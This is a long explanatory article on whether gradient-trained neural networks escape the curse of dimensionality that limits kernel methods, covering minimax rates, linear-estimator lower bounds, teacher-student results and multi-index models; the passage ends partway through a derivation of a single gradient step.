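# Do neural networks trained by gradient descent escape the curse of dimensionality that limits kernel methods?

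## Excess risk, the curse of dimensionality, kernels and networks

The curse of dimensionality is the often exponential growth in the data a learning method needs as the number of input coordinates rises. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase while working on dynamic programming, a technique for solving decision problems in stages, and statisticians soon encountered the same problem in prediction.

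Kernel methods predict by using a fixed function to measure how similar a new input is to each training example. Their theory is mature, and the curse of dimensionality limits them on many problems. Neural networks replace the fixed function with layers of weights, which gradient descent adjusts in small steps to reduce the training error. Many theorists hold that this adjustment lets a network pick out the few combinations of input variables that matter, so the number of irrelevant variables has little effect. Others doubt that the theorems behind this view describe networks as people train them, or point to kernel methods that adapt in a similar way and to simple targets that gradient descent struggles to learn.

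### Regression and excess risk

The theory mostly concerns regression. The data are n pairs (x_i, y_i), where each input x_i is a list of d numbers and each label y_i is a single number that follows the rule

y_i = f(x_i) + noise.

The function f is the unknown target, the noise averages to zero, and d is the ambient dimension. A learning method turns the n pairs into a predictor f̂, whose risk is its expected squared error on a fresh pair. Even f has positive risk because the noise is unpredictable, so theorists use the excess risk of f̂, which is its risk minus the risk of f, the best possible predictor. If the noise has variance 0.25 and a predictor has an expected squared error of 0.35, its excess risk is 0.1.

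With squared error, the excess risk also equals the average of (f̂(x) − f(x))² over fresh inputs, as Suzuki and Akiyama (2020) point out in *Benefit of Deep Learning with Non-Convex Noisy Gradient Descent*. They distinguish it from the generalisation gap, which is a predictor's error on fresh data minus its error on the training data. The gap typically shrinks like 1/√n, while the excess risk can shrink faster, so comparing two methods only by their gaps can miss a difference in how fast their excess risks shrink.

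No method does well on every target. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, gives the standard proof for noiseless binary labels, which shows that for any learning method and sample size, there are problems on which the expected error is arbitrarily close to that of a coin toss. Any positive result must therefore assume a restricted class of targets. The minimax risk of a class is the smallest worst-case expected excess risk that any method can achieve over the targets in that class, and the minimax rate is how fast this risk falls as the sample size n grows. One can also consider only certain methods, such as kernel methods, and ask for the best rate among them.

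### The classical rate

The oldest restriction is smoothness, which means roughly that f has s bounded derivatives. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) gives the exact definition, which also covers fractional s. In this definition, s = q + t, where q is a whole number and 0 < t ≤ 1. The partial derivatives of order q must exist and differ between any two points by at most a constant times d^t, where d is the distance between the points. For s = 1, the condition is only that f has a bounded slope, which is called Lipschitz continuity.

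Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best possible speed for this class. For the excess risk it is

n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

(Stone's exponent is half as large because it refers to the distance between f̂ and f, and the excess risk is the square of that distance.) If we ignore all constants, setting the expression equal to 0.1 gives n = 10^(1 + d/(2s)) and the following sample sizes.

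| Derivatives s | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10^6 | 10^51 |
| 2 | 32 | 3,200 | 10^26 |
| 10 | 13 | 32 | 10^6 |

Ten dimensions and one derivative already call for a million samples. At a hundred dimensions the figure is far beyond any dataset.

Bach derives the top row's rate from a simple predictor. It divides the unit cube in d dimensions into small cubes of side h and predicts the average label in each. The target varies by about h within a small cube, which adds a squared error of about h². There are h^(-d) small cubes, so each holds about n·h^d samples, and the noise left after averaging their labels adds about 1/(n·h^d). The two errors are equal at h = n^(-1/(d+2)), where each is n^(-2/(d+2)). For an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions, h is about 0.32, so there are 10^5 small cubes, and each needs about ten samples. In a hundred dimensions, the same error requires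 10^50 small cubes with about ten samples each.

The rate is a lower bound for all methods, including neural networks, so no method can beat it. A moderately large dataset does not help either. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) notes that the error no longer falls to zero if d grows in proportion to log n. For a million samples, log n is about 14, and with s = 1 and d = 14 the formula gives an error near 0.18.

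More smoothness helps, as the lower rows of the table show, and kernel methods with a well-chosen penalty can exploit it. Bach warns, though, that the constants hidden in such rates may grow exponentially with d. When the target is only modestly smooth and d is large, escaping the curse requires assuming some further structure. The question of whether networks escape it therefore makes sense only for classes of targets with such structure, and the comparison is about which methods can exploit that structure without having it specified in advance.

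### Linear estimators

Many classical predictors share one form:

f̂(x) = Σ_i y_i φ_i(x_1, …, x_n, x).

The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights φ_i may depend in any way on the training inputs and on x, but not on the labels. Statisticians call such a predictor a linear estimator because it is linear in the labels, though it can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x.

For example, five-nearest-neighbour prediction averages the labels of the five training inputs closest to x, so φ_i is 1/5 for those five and 0 for the rest. A decision tree that uses the labels to choose its splits does not meet the definition, because its weights depend on the labels.

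Kernel ridge regression takes a little more work. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, for instance exp(−‖x − x′‖²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. The method then looks for the function g that minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − g(x_i))² + λ‖g‖².

The norm ‖g‖ comes with the kernel and is large for functions that the kernel treats as complicated, and λ sets the price of complexity. The minimiser has a closed form, f̂(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), where the vector α equals (K + nλI)^(-1) y and K is the n-by-n table of similarities between training inputs. The labels y enter once, multiplied by a matrix that the inputs alone determine. So f̂ is a linear estimator, with weights (K + nλI)^(-1) applied to the vector of similarities between x and the training inputs. These weights can be negative, unlike those of the neighbour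 rule, and Bach traces the method's ability to profit from smoothness to that freedom. (A practitioner who picks λ or the kernel by checking errors on held-out labels steps slightly outside the definition.)

The formula allows any φ_i, so a lower bound on the error of all linear estimators applies to every fixed kernel. Suzuki and Akiyama prove such a bound using the convex hull of a class of targets, which is the set of all weighted averages of targets in the class.

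### Two-layer networks, lazy training and feature learning

A two-layer network with M hidden neurons computes

f̂(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j), with j running from 1 to M.

Each hidden neuron takes a weighted combination of the inputs, adds an offset b_j, and applies a fixed function σ, often the ReLU, max(0, t). The vectors w_j are the hidden weights, the numbers a_j are the output weights, and M is the width. Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the average squared error on the training data would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, as in ridge regression, so each step also shrinks every weight slightly.

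Kernel ridge regression minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and a formula gives its single minimum. A network's training error is not convex in the hidden weights, so gradient descent can in principle stall far from the best solution, and the solution it reaches may depend on where it started.

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found in 2018 that this difficulty disappears in a certain limit. Give the network a very large width, with the standard scaling of the weights. Each weight then needs to move only a tiny distance for the sum over all neurons to fit the data. Over such short distances the network is almost exactly its first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

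f̂(x; θ) ≈ f̂(x; θ₀) + ∇f̂(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, so training it is a kernel method. The kernel is the inner product of ∇f̂(x; θ₀) and ∇f̂(x′; θ₀), the neural tangent kernel or NTK. In the limit the kernel stays constant during training and no longer depends on the random draw of the initial weights. Once one subtracts the initial output of the network, the trained predictor is a linear estimator, and Suzuki and Akiyama observe that this holds whether one adds a ridge penalty or stops training early. The random feature model, which freezes the hidden weights at random values and trains only the output weights, belongs to the same class.

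Theorists call this the lazy regime. The opposite is feature learning, or the rich regime, in which the hidden weights move far enough to line up with the directions that matter for the target. The gradient for a hidden weight vector shows why the two differ. Up to a constant factor, one step of gradient descent adds to w_j the sum over the training examples of

(y_i − f̂(x_i)) · a_j · σ′(w_j · x_i + b_j) · x_i.

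The first factor contains the labels, so the direction in which w_j turns depends partly on them. If the steps are large enough in total to turn w_j noticeably, the function σ(w_j · x + b_j) also depends on the labels, and the trained network is no longer a linear estimator.

According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the relation between initialisation scale, learning rate and width determines whether a network trains in the lazy regime or learns features, even at infinite width, and practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews work that links feature learning to finite width and small initial weights, with a continuum of behaviours between the two regimes. A theorem about neural networks trained by gradient descent can therefore describe either a fixed kernel or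 a network that learns features, depending on the scaling it assumes.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

The structure that most of this literature assumes is the multi-index model. In the notation of Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, the target has the form

f(x) = g(Lx),

where L is a matrix with r rows and d columns and g, the link function, takes r numbers as input. The rows of L span the index space, and r, the relevant dimension, is the smallest number of rows that will do. When r is 1 the target is a single-index model.

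As an example, take 100 independent inputs and let

u = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + … + x_100)/10,

v = (x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − … − x_100)/10,

y = sin(u) + |v| + noise.

Here d is 100 and r is 2. Every input affects the output, so we can't simplify the problem by dropping coordinates, and the inputs spread out in all 100 dimensions. But the pair (u, v) determines the output up to noise. Only the plane that the two combinations span is well defined, because u + v and u − v would work equally well with a different g.

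The target has bounded slope, so the s = 1 row of the table applies. A guarantee that relies on smoothness alone needs about 10^51 samples for an excess risk of 0.1. If u and v were known in advance, the problem would be two-dimensional and need about 100. Finding the unknown plane takes more samples, and Bruna and Hsu estimate that locating the index space to within an error δ takes on the order of dr/δ². A plane that is off by δ changes the prediction by roughly δ and the squared error by roughly δ², so δ² = 0.1 matches the target accuracy and requires about 2,000 samples. These figures ignore constants, which would have to be enormous to close a gap of that size.

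For targets with m bounded derivatives, Bach gives a rough general rate of n^(-m/d). He says that when the target depends on only r directions, a neural network can improve this rate to n^(-m/r) if its training problem is solved correctly, while a kernel method cannot.

In the related teacher-student setting, the labels come from an unknown network, the teacher, plus noise, and another network, the student, is trained to match the teacher. A teacher with r hidden neurons is a multi-index model with at most r relevant directions. Suzuki and Akiyama's teacher has infinitely many neurons, so it has no small r, but it is still simple because the neurons' contributions decay at a set rate.

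### Representation, sample size and search

The claim that networks escape the curse may mean that they can express the target, that a moderate number of samples is enough to identify it, or that training finds it. For this reason, Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats approximation, generalisation and optimisation separately. Arguments in this area often go wrong by confusing them.

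A ReLU network with fewer than twenty hidden neurons can closely approximate the example above, whatever the ambient dimension. Two neurons represent |v| exactly, since |v| = max(0, v) + max(0, −v), and a dozen or so more approximate sin(u) closely over the range where u usually falls. However, the existence of such weights does not guarantee that any procedure will find them.

Whether n samples determine the target is a statistical question, separate from computing time. The estimate of dr/δ² samples comes from an idealised procedure that lays a fine grid over all possible r-dimensional subspaces, fits the data with each one, and keeps the best. In the example the grid has very roughly (1/δ)^(dr) members, or 10^100. The sample size needed to choose reliably among N candidates grows only with the logarithm of N, so a few thousand samples can single out one plane among so many. Beyond multi-index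 models, *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves a rate for a variation space that stays near n^(-1/2) however large d becomes. This space consists of the functions that combinations of neurons with bounded total weight can express.

A search over 10^100 planes is infeasible, so the remaining question is whether gradient descent, or any other fast procedure, can find a good predictor in reasonable time, and how many extra samples it needs. The lazy regime gives a partial answer, because one can prove that training reduces the error there. But Zhao cautions that such a theorem may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning, and a network in that regime is only a linear estimator. Outside the lazy regime, the training problem is non-convex, and convergence needs a separate argument for each class of targets.

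For some multi-index models, even the best fast algorithm appears to need many more samples than exhaustive search, a difference called a computational-statistical gap. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) allows exponential-time algorithms on the statistical side, but only specific families, such as methods that use gradients or queries, on the computational side. As evidence for such gaps, theorists prove that no algorithm in a broad family succeeds below a certain sample size, and they conjecture that the same holds for every polynomial-time algorithm. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) proves lower bounds of this type for rotationally symmetric input distributions and constructs estimators that use extra samples to run faster.

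## The view that no linear method can match a trained network

Suzuki and Akiyama argue that kernel methods fall behind networks because kernel predictions are linear in the training labels, so neither more computing time nor a better kernel would help. Any linear estimator's worst-case error over a class of target functions equals its worst-case error over all averages of those functions. For the functions that small networks compute, the averages form a much larger class, which takes more data to learn. A network trained by a noisy form of gradient descent does not have this property, and they prove an error bound for it that falls faster with the number of training examples than any linear estimator's worst-case error can.

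### The convex-hull argument

Hayakawa and Suzuki proved the property for randomly drawn inputs in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (2019). David Donoho and co-authors had found a related result in 1990 for fixed inputs, under a symmetry condition on the class.

The proof is short. Take any linear estimator, write φ_i(x) for the weight it gives to the i-th label when predicting at x, and let ξ_i be the noise in that label, with variance σ². Since y_i = f(x_i) + ξ_i, the prediction splits in two:

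f̂(x) = Σ_i f(x_i) φ_i(x) + Σ_i ξ_i φ_i(x).

Now subtract f(x), square, and average over the noise while holding the inputs fixed. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes and the expected squared error at x is

(Σ_i f(x_i) φ_i(x) − f(x))² + σ² Σ_i φ_i(x)².

Averaging over x and the training inputs gives the excess risk, R(f) = B(f) + V. The term V does not depend on f, because the weights φ_i do not depend on the labels. The term B(f) is the average square of an expression that is linear in f. If that expression equals 0.3 for a target f and −0.1 for a target g, it equals 0.1 for the target halfway between them. Its square there is 0.01, while the squares for f and g average 0.05.

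In general the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. For a mixture h = tf + (1 − t)g, with t between 0 and 1, this gives

R(h) ≤ t R(f) + (1 − t) R(g),

and the right-hand side is at most the larger of R(f) and R(g). Repeating the step covers averages of any number of targets, and a continuity argument covers their limits. No function in the convex hull is therefore harder for this estimator than the hardest target in the original class. The hull contains the class, so the two worst cases are equal. The same holds for every linear estimator, including the best one, and hence

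R_lin(F) = R_lin(hull of F),

where R_lin is the smallest worst-case excess risk that any linear estimator can reach over a class F.

The proof fails for a trained network at the step where f drops out of V. The hidden weights move in response to the labels, so the effect of the noise on the predictor depends on the target. The network trained on labels from h is also not the average of the networks trained on labels from f and from g. Its error on h can be much larger than its error on f or g, so a trained network could do well on the class and badly on the hull.

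The theorem holds even for a kernel chosen with full knowledge of the class and the input distribution, but not for one that changes with the labels. It concerns the worst case, ruling out a single linear estimator that does well on every member of a class whose hull is hard. For any one target, though, some linear estimator does very well, such as ridge regression on a single feature proportional to the target. Other methods besides networks also escape this limit by adapting to the labels. In the 1990s, for example, Donoho and co-authors showed that wavelet shrinkage, which expands the data in localised waves and discards the small coefficients, can beat every linear estimator.

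### An example with one jump

Hayakawa and Suzuki illustrate the theorem with step functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that have at most k jumps, with a cap on the total size of the jumps. Averaging steps that rise from 0 to 1 at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on gives a staircase, which approaches the straight line f(x) = x as the steps become more numerous and more closely spaced. The closed hull contains every function whose total rise and fall stays within the cap, even when k is 1.

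For this class, Hayakawa and Suzuki derive a lower bound of order n^(-1/2) on the error of any linear estimator. A deep ReLU network achieves an error of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better than order 1/n.

A rough calculation gives the same two rates. Suppose the target has one jump of size 1, and a linear estimator predicts by averaging the labels in a window of width w. Within a distance of about w from the jump, its error is of order 1, which adds about w to the excess risk. Each window holds about nw samples, so the noise adds about 1/(nw). The two terms are equal at w = n^(-1/2), where the excess risk is of order n^(-1/2). A method that uses the labels to locate the jump can find it to within about 1/n, the typical spacing of the inputs, and then average everything on either side. Misplacing the jump by 1/n adds about 1/n to the excess risk. With 10,000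 samples, and ignoring constants, the excess risk is 0.01 for the linear estimator and 0.0001 for the method that locates the jump.

The input here is one-dimensional, so the curse of dimensionality does not cause this gap. Hayakawa and Suzuki use the hull to explain several earlier separations between deep networks and linear estimators, including those for piecewise smooth functions and single-index models. But they study the network that best fits the training data within a restricted class, and they assume ideal optimisation instead of analysing gradient descent.

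In the lecture slides *Deep Learning Theory*, Suzuki (2024) states the principle more loosely, saying that linear estimators have difficulty with any property that averaging destroys. For example, the average of two functions with three jumps each can have six jumps. Averaging also destroys dependence on a single direction, because the average of a function of x_1 and a function of x_2 depends on both. For one class of single-index targets with s derivatives, whose smoothness may vary from place to place, the slides give a rate of n^(-(2s+d)/(2s+2d)) for linear estimators and n^(-2s/(2s+1)) for a deep network, again without considering optimisation. With s = 1 and d = 10, these rates are about n^(-0.55) and n^(-0.67).

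### From a larger hull to a slower rate

A larger hull alone does not give a quantitative result. For networks, that result comes from isolated bumps, which are functions close to zero except near one point.

Averaging neurons that point in many directions can produce a bump in more than one dimension. A single hidden neuron cannot, because its output is constant along every direction perpendicular to its weight vector. Suzuki and Akiyama use Bunpei Irie and Sei Miyake's 1988 integral formula to write the Gaussian bump exp(−‖x − c‖²/(2h²)) as an average of neurons with the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e^(−u)), up to a tiny error. The weights in the class are bounded, so a narrower bump must also be lower. A bump of width h has height about h^b, where b depends on the class.

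The unit cube splits into h^(-d) small cubes of side h, and the hull contains a bump for each. A linear estimator with a small worst-case error must do well on all of these targets with the same weights. A small cube holds about n·h^d samples, so weights that can follow a bump there give the estimate a noise variance of 1/(n·h^d) over a volume of h^d, which adds 1/n to the excess risk. Following bumps in every small cube adds h^(-d)/n. If the weights instead smooth the bumps away and the target is a bump, the estimator misses it, which adds the bump's squared height times its volume, h^(2b)·h^d.

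The excess risk is at least of the order of the smaller of these two costs, by a theorem that Shuanglin Zhang, Man-Yu Wong and Zhongguo Zheng published in 2002. This holds for every h, so one can pick the h that makes the bound largest. The costs are equal at h = n^(-1/(2b+2d)), which gives

R_lin ≥ n^(-(2b+d)/(2b+2d)),

up to constants and a factor that shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of n. A method that responds to the labels can avoid most of the cost by finding out where the bump is and following the labels only there.

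The exponent equals 1/2 + b/(2(b+d)), which falls towards 1/2 as d grows, while the classical exponent 2s/(2s+d) falls towards zero. The exponents differ because a general smooth target can have a bump in every small cube, so smoothing the bumps away adds squared error of order h^(2s). Here each hard target has only one bump, which fills very little of the whole cube in high dimension. Suzuki and Akiyama call the fall towards 1/2 a curse of dimensionality, but in their bound the rate only slows from close to 1/n to close to 1/√n, and the required sample size does not grow exponentially with d.

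The limit of 1/2 applies to this construction, not to linear estimators in general. Hayakawa and Suzuki also study sparse sums of wavelets in which the i-th largest coefficient is at most a constant times i^(-1/p), so a smaller p means stronger sparsity. They further require the sum of the squared coefficients beyond position m to be at most a constant times m^(-β). They show that, for a fixed p, varying β can make the linear rate arbitrarily slow.

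The same kind of error calculation as before explains this. One coefficient of size m^(-β/2) may be at any of the first m positions. A linear estimator that includes all of these positions has an error of m/n from noise, and one that ignores them can have an error of m^(-β). Balancing the two errors gives a rate of n^(-β/(β+1)), which barely falls with n when β is close to zero. For a range of larger β, the network rate is n^(-2α/(2α+1)) with α = 1/p − 1/2, or n^(-3/4) at p = 1/2. Hayakawa and Suzuki had no network bound for the range in which the linear rate becomes arbitrarily slow.

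### A teacher with infinitely many neurons

To these statistical results Suzuki and Akiyama added a training algorithm. Their teacher is the two-layer network

f(x) = Σ_j j^(-2α₁) v_j σ_j(w_j · (x, 1)), with j running from 1 to infinity,

where (x, 1) is the input with a constant 1 appended. The student has to learn the weights w_j and v_j, while the factors j^(-2α₁) are fixed and known. The functions σ_j are rescaled sigmoids,

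σ_j(u) = j^(-2sα₂) σ(j^(2α₂) u), with s at least 3,

so later neurons are steeper and lower and add ever finer detail in ever smaller amounts. The teacher's weights must also satisfy Σ_j j^(2γ)(‖w_j‖² + v_j²) ≤ 1, which forces the later weights to be small. The constants α₁, α₂ and γ set the speed of the decay. (A smooth clipping function keeps each v_j bounded, for technical reasons.)

The exponent b for the bumps follows from the same constants:

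b = (α₁ + (s+1)α₂) / (α₂ − γ/2).

The denominator comes from how steep the j-th neuron can get, which limits how narrow a bump can be. The numerator reflects how little height remains at that width.

The student is a finite-width version of the same network. Training runs gradient descent on the average squared error plus a weight penalty (λ/2) Σ_j j²(‖w_j‖² + v_j²), and adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to every weight at each step. With step size η, the noise has variance 2η/β, where β is the inverse temperature, unrelated to the β of the wavelet example. This process is called Langevin dynamics. The noise lets the weights escape poor local minima, so training can converge even when the training error is not convex, although the number of steps may grow exponentially with n.

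After enough small steps the weights behave almost like a random draw from a fixed distribution. Its density is proportional to

exp(−β × average squared error) × a Gaussian density.

This has the form of a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs about the weights given the data. The Gaussian factor, which comes from the weight penalty, is the prior, and the exponential factor is the likelihood of the labels. Suzuki and Akiyama set β to the smaller of n/(2U²) and n, where U bounds the size of the noise, and λ to 1/β. When β is n/(2U²), the exponential factor is exactly the likelihood for normal noise of variance U².

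Statisticians have tools for showing that such a posterior concentrates around the truth, and with them the excess risk of the trained student is at most of order n^(-γ/(α₁+1)), plus a term for unfinished training. The bound requires γ to be less than α₁ + 1/2. With γ = α₁ it is

n^(-α₁/(α₁+1)),

which approaches 1/n as α₁ grows. The dimension d does not appear in the exponent, though the constant in front may still depend on it. The decay of the neurons does the work. A student of width about n^(1/(2(α₁+1))) is enough, and for a million samples and α₁ = 3 that is roughly six neurons.

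Suzuki and Akiyama compare the two rates for s = 3 and α₁ = γ = α₂/4, and print b = 17/3 for this case. Their own formula, which the proof in their appendix confirms, gives (1 + 16)/(4 − 1/2) = 34/7, or about 4.86. Subtracting γ instead of γ/2 in the denominator gives 17/3. The correction slightly strengthens their conclusion, since a smaller b means a slower linear rate. For α₁ = 3 and d = 10, the linear exponent is 0.66 instead of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the network, and the network's rate is faster from five dimensions up instead of six. In their ICLR 2021 slides, they use other parameter values and describe the network's rate as "free from curse of dim."

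These results describe the limit of large n, which is very remote in the worked example. With α₁ = γ = 3 and α₂ = 12, the second neuron of the teacher can contribute at most 2^(-81) to the output, about 4 × 10^(-25), so in practice the teacher is a single sigmoid neuron of modest steepness. The proof of the linear bound builds its bumps from later neurons as n grows. Ignoring constants, it reaches the second neuron only at about 10^188 samples, and it gives no reason to expect a gap for smaller samples. Lowering α₂ to 4 reduces this figure to about 10^53, and the network's rate is still faster.

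Suzuki and Akiyama say the lower bound "would not be tight", and they expect the network's advantage to hold much more widely. They value the result because the rates differ even when the class of targets and the dimension stay fixed. Earlier work by Behrooz Ghorbani and co-authors let the dimension grow with the sample size, and in that setting the excess risk of kernel methods need not go to zero.

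### ReLU teachers with a fixed number of neurons

A later paper of theirs drops the decaying coefficients and the smooth activations. Akiyama and Suzuki (2022), in *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings*, take a teacher of the form

f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j · x), with j running from 1 to m,

where each a_j is 1 or −1, the width m is at most d, and the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere. The weight vectors are bounded, and a condition on the matrix that they form keeps each of them away from the span of the others.

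The average of two such teachers is a network with up to 2m neurons, each with half its former output weight. In ten dimensions, a teacher of width 10 has 100 hidden weights, and the average of a thousand of them has up to 10,000 neurons and 100,000 hidden weights. The hull has no limit on width, and by the convex-hull argument a linear estimator has the same worst-case error on the narrow teachers as on these wide networks.

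The resulting lower bound for linear estimators is

n^(-(d+2)/(2d+2)),

again up to a factor that shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of n. This is the earlier formula with b = 1, which corresponds to bumps whose height is proportional to their width. The trained student has an excess risk of order (log n)/n for fixed m. In ten dimensions the exponents are 12/22, or about 0.55, for linear estimators and 1 for the student. The table gives the samples needed for an excess risk of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. For comparison, the last column uses Stone's classical rate for targets with a bounded slope and no further structure.

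| Dimension d | Linear exponent | Linear estimators, at least | Trained student | Any method, bounded slope only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1,000 | 100 | 10^4 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 4,600 | 100 | 10^12 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 9,100 | 100 | 10^102 |

However large d becomes, the linear figure stays below 10,000, the square of the student's figure. These are lower bounds, so the best linear estimator may need far more, but the theorem does not establish an exponential requirement.

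The printed proof of the linear bound also has a gap. Akiyama and Suzuki build their bump by averaging, over the coordinates j from 2 to d, the functions

−max(0, x_j) + ½ max(0, x_j + 2Δx_1) + ½ max(0, x_j − 2Δx_1),

where Δ is a small number. Each of these is a tent over the strip where x_j is close to zero. The average is largest at the point (1, 0, …, 0), and a lemma states that it vanishes outside a small box around that point. This fails in three or more dimensions, where one coordinate can be large while another is zero. With d = 3 and Δ = 0.1, the point (0.8, 0.6, 0) lies far outside the box, and the function equals 0.04 there against 0.1 at its peak. Because the function is not confined to a small region, the count of separate bumps does not go through as written. The theorem itself is probably sound, since averages of more ReLU neurons do form properly localised bumps, much as the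 sigmoids do in the earlier paper.

The student has the same width as the teacher and trains in two phases. The first is noisy gradient descent with weight decay on all the weights. At the end of this phase, every teacher neuron has a student neuron with the same sign and roughly the same direction and size. The algorithm then moves the magnitude of each output weight into the hidden weights, which leaves the network's output unchanged because max(0, cu) = c·max(0, u) for positive c. The second phase is gradient descent on the hidden weights alone, without noise or weight decay. Near the teacher's weights the training error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, so the student converges to the teacher quickly.

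The full bound on the student's excess risk is proportional to m⁵(log n)/n and worsens sharply if the teacher's weight vectors are close to linearly dependent. Estimating md unknown weights from noisy labels normally gives an excess risk of order md/n, yet d does not appear explicitly in this bound. It enters through log n, because the theorem requires n to be exponentially large in d, which makes log n at least of order d.

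Akiyama and Suzuki ran one experiment, with ten input coordinates, ten neurons and 1,000 training examples. The teacher network added the positive parts of the first five coordinates and subtracted those of the other five. This target depends on all ten directions, so the student could exploit the small number of neurons but not a small relevant dimension. In the noisy phase, the training and test losses fell and then levelled off. Both dropped again at the start of the second phase, as the strong convexity predicts, and the training loss then levelled off because of the label noise. They did not train a kernel method on the same data, so the experiment tests their account of training but not the gap to linear estimators.

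## The view that gradient descent finds the few directions that matter

Suzuki and Akiyama hold the input dimension d fixed as the sample size grows. Jason Lee, Alex Damian, Andrea Montanari, Denny Wu and their co-authors let d grow, and find that the gap between networks and kernel methods widens with it. Their targets are multi-index models f(x) = g(Lx), where g is a polynomial of degree p in r variables and r is much smaller than d. The inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions, so the inputs alone don't reveal which directions matter. On this account, a kernel method has to learn a general polynomial in d variables, which takes about d^p samples. A network uses its early gradient steps to find the r relevant directions, and then only has to fit a polynomial in r variables.

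### Why kernels need about d^p samples

A polynomial of degree p in d variables has about d^p/p! coefficients when d is large, or about 4 × 10^10 for d = 1,000 and p = 4. A multi-index target has far fewer unknowns, but a linear estimator cannot take advantage of that.

For fixed training inputs, a linear estimator's prediction always lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by φ_1, …, φ_n. Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree p in a single unknown direction u, such as (u·x)³ − 3(u·x), and is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. As u runs through all directions, these targets spread almost evenly over a space of close to d^p/p! dimensions. On average, the n-dimensional space captures a fraction of about n·p!/d^p of their squared size. With a million samples in the example above, this fraction is about one in 40,000.

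Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a sharper statement for rotation-invariant kernels, which give two inputs the same similarity after both are rotated in the same way. The Gaussian kernel is rotation-invariant, and so is the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth with the usual random initialisation. If inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and n is smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by a factor of any small power of d, the excess risk of such a kernel method is at least that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression achieves this lower bound. For the target x_1³ − 3x_1, a rotation-invariant kernel method needs n to be about d³ before it can beat a predictor that always outputs zero.

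The theorem is stronger than the convex-hull argument in two ways. It holds for each individual target, not only for the worst one in a class. It also holds even when the coefficients α_i in the sum Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i) are chosen with knowledge of the target, so replacing the squared loss with another loss does not help. However, it is narrower, covering only rotation-invariant kernels and inputs on a sphere.

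For a fixed degree p, a sample size of d^p is polynomial in d, which is milder than the exponential growth that "curse of dimensionality" usually suggests. Kernels still suffer from the curse when the target is smooth but not a polynomial. Each additional power of d in the sample size lets the kernel learn one more degree, so no fixed power of d brings the excess risk to zero, even when the target is bounded and depends on a single direction.

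In the standard theory, kernel ridge regression converges at a rate independent of the dimension d when the target belongs to the kernel's function space, as Follain and Bach (2025) recall in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*. However, that rate is multiplied by a factor that depends on the target's norm in that space. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, show that for several common kernels, the norm of even the simple function f(x) = x_1 grows without limit as d rises. In one of their simulations, they fitted a kernel method to 100 noiseless samples of sin(2πx_1), and its prediction flattened into a straight line as they added irrelevant inputs.

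Donhauser and colleagues also extend the barrier to inputs that don't lie on a sphere, including Gaussian inputs, but with a looser bound. For Gaussian inputs, this bound no longer excludes polynomials of degree four once n exceeds about d. The exponent p for Gaussian inputs therefore relies on the dimension count and on the fact that a Gaussian vector in high dimension closely resembles a point on a sphere. When the inputs vary mainly in a few directions, a smaller effective dimension replaces d, as Wortsman and Loureiro prove for one kernel in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025).

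### What one gradient step finds

Ghorbani and colleagues could show that training beats the lazy regime when the target is a single neuron, because of an earlier proof that gradient descent learns such a target. For functions of several directions, they knew that a small network could approximate the target but had no general proof that gradient descent would find that network. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) gave such a proof for a large class of polynomials in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*.

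Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. They first subtract the mean and the best linear fit from the labels. The ReLU network starts with random hidden weights of length about one, arranged in pairs that cancel, so its initial output is exactly zero. Training then takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay that exactly cancels the old weights. Up to a constant factor, what remains of each weight vector w is the average over the training set of

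y_i · 1{w · x_i > 0} · x_i,

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The new weight vector is an average of label times input over the examples that activate the neuron.

Take the target y = x_1x_2 in 1,000 dimensions. Averaged over all examples, label times input is zero, by symmetry. The activation condition breaks the symmetry. Given x_1 and x_2, the neuron is active with probability of about

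1/2 + (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)/√(2π),

because the other 998 terms of w · x add up to almost a standard normal variable. The neuron is thus active slightly more often when x_2 has the same sign as w_2, and likewise for x_1. Working out the average with this probability gives, to leading order,

(w_2, w_1, 0, …, 0)/√(2π).

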